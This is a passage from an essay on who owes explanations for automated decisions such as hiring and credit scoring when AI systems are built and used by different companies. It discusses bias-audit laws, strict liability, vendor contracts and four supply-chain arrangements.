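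Even a buyer who is willing to reject a tool needs to know when to do so. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and puts every obligation on employers. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets, and one study found that only 5 per cent of employers had posted the required reports. Vendor secrecy may not be the main cause, since the law's vague scope also lets employers decide that it doesn't cover them. But a law that relies on employers to reject bad tools should at least require vendors to state, before a sale, which explanations a tool can support.

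### Developers who don't understand their own models

The argument assumes that the developer knows the parts or is best placed to find out about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* says that even the designers of self-training systems typically "do not, and cannot" understand how those systems operate. "Cannot" is too sweeping now that researchers can describe many parts of some networks, but nobody has a full account of a large model.

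The developer of a closed model is still better placed than anyone else to explain it, because it has the weights. But if nobody can say faithfully how a language model arrived at 18 points for experience, neither the developer nor the employer can owe that account. The developer can still owe the employer its test results, a list of known weaknesses and a plain statement that it has no such account. It also shouldn't advertise the model for decisions that require one.

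A developer may not know there is anything to report. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company in the chain may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may appear only when several companies' technologies interact. The employer is more likely to notice such a problem, so information also has to pass from the employer back to the developer.

Some philosophers conclude from this ignorance that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias started the debate on this "responsibility gap", which Lima and colleagues summarise, by arguing that nobody can control or predict such a machine well enough to be responsible for its actions. One response is that a person or company can accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have done by promising to answer for any accidents their cars cause.

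### Liability without an explanation

The law can impose that sort of responsibility on companies that haven't volunteered for it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it was not careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to the makers of defective components and software. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, says in its review of Cobbe and colleagues that the many-hands problem had already prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems.

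Strict liability shows that a company can be responsible for a system without understanding it, which completely separates the two halves of explicability. But it doesn't refute the argument for a shared duty, which concerns explanations, not compensation. A rejected candidate who received money would still not know whether the career break had counted against her, or whether to expect the same from the next employer. Someone also has to establish that a component was defective, so it still matters who can examine the parts.

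It could help indirectly. A company that must pay whether or not it understood its product has a financial reason to understand it better.

### Secrets, contracts and passing the blame

Some of the missing knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests the most likely reason is commercial confidentiality. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim liability for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them. Many call themselves data processors rather than controllers, even when they use customers' data for their own purposes.

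An explanation is still possible. A provider that refuses to release its test results could release them, so its contract doesn't excuse it. A real trade secret may justify showing the material only to a regulator or judge, as the EU does for credit scores. The small employer, by contrast, didn't write the contract and has little power to change it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By those criteria, a large provider would bear more of the duty than the contract suggests.

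Telling two companies that they share a duty carries a danger. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions under which accountability fails, including the spread of responsibility across organisations and active efforts to shift blame. Accountability may also fail without bad motives on the part of engineers. Sharma and Molamohammadi write that, in supply chains of separate modules, work outside a developer's own module "feels beyond developer control".

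A shared duty should therefore be divided into separate duties that someone can check. The deployer owes the affected person the whole explanation, and the developer owes the deployer specific things, such as version records, test results and access for reruns. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that name who must correct which kind of bias and by when. They also recommend logging the version and threshold behind each screening decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of which company holds each layer of a system, but adds that recording a company as the owner doesn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control.

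### Four arrangements

How the duty divides depends on who built the system and whether the companies have any dealings with each other.

| Arrangement | Who knows the setting | Who can study the parts | Who should answer the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank builds and uses its own model | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| A lender buys a score from a credit bureau | The lender | The bureau | The lender for the decision, the bureau for the score |
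| An employer adapts a general-purpose model | The employer | Mainly the model's maker | The employer, with information from the maker |
| An employer uses an open-weight model with no contract | The employer | Anyone with the skill and computing power | The employer |

If the bank **builds and uses the model in-house**, it has no other company to blame, and it shouldn't be able to blame its own departments either. The bank as a whole knows what its data team built, even if its lending team doesn't. Purely in-house systems may be rarer than the term suggests. Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that even systems a company builds itself often rely on complex supply chains. If the bank's model uses a rented language model to read payslips, knowledge of that part is split between the bank and its supplier.

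The split is easiest to repair when a lender buys an applicant's credit score from a bureau, because the two companies have a contract and can contact each other. Laws still differ on which company must answer. Brian Nougrères reports that Colombia requires whoever rejects a loan application to give the objective reasons in writing on request, while Uruguay gives people a right to information from whoever is responsible for the database. The EU's highest court put the duty on the scoring company. The argument for sharing the duty supports both choices, since the bureau can't explain the lender's threshold and the lender can't explain the score. But the applicant should be able to put all her questions to the lender that refused her, and the lender should get any answers it needs from the bureau.

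Suppose an employer rents a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it on its own past hiring decisions. The employer is now partly a developer, and it knows which people it used to hire, which the model's original maker doesn't. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and fine-tuned models to a blended soup. Nobody can pick out the maker's contribution by looking at the finished model.

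The employer can still run the same CV through the original and the adapted version. If only the adapted version marks the candidate down for a career break, the adaptation is probably the cause, and the employer has to answer for it. If both do, the employer should ask the maker why, but it must still give the candidate an explanation because it chose to use the model. The maker's choices can also limit what the employer can correct. Hopkins and colleagues found that a downstream company can undo a fairness constraint from the original model, but then does less well on its other aims.

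Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act for making a company that repurposes a model responsible for how someone else had trained it. They feared that such companies would pretend to comply. The final Act requires the original provider to cooperate, but lets it opt out by ruling out high-risk uses, so much of the criticism still applies.

The maker of an open-weight model may never learn that the employer exists, in which case it can't keep the employer informed, answer its questions or agree on a division of duties. Cobbe and colleagues raise the same difficulty about joint controllers in data protection law, who must agree on their duties even though companies in a supply chain may not know of each other.

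The claim that the developer can best study the parts is also much weaker here, because the employer can keep the exact version of the model it used, rerun it as often as it likes and hire someone to examine its internals. Only the developer fully knows how it trained the model, so it should publish accurate documentation and any serious faults it discovers, but it owes these to everyone, not to one candidate in particular. Nearly all of the duty to the candidate therefore falls on the employer. A small firm with nobody who can test a language model may find even a free one expensive to use responsibly, and might be better off with a points-based form that its recruiter can read.
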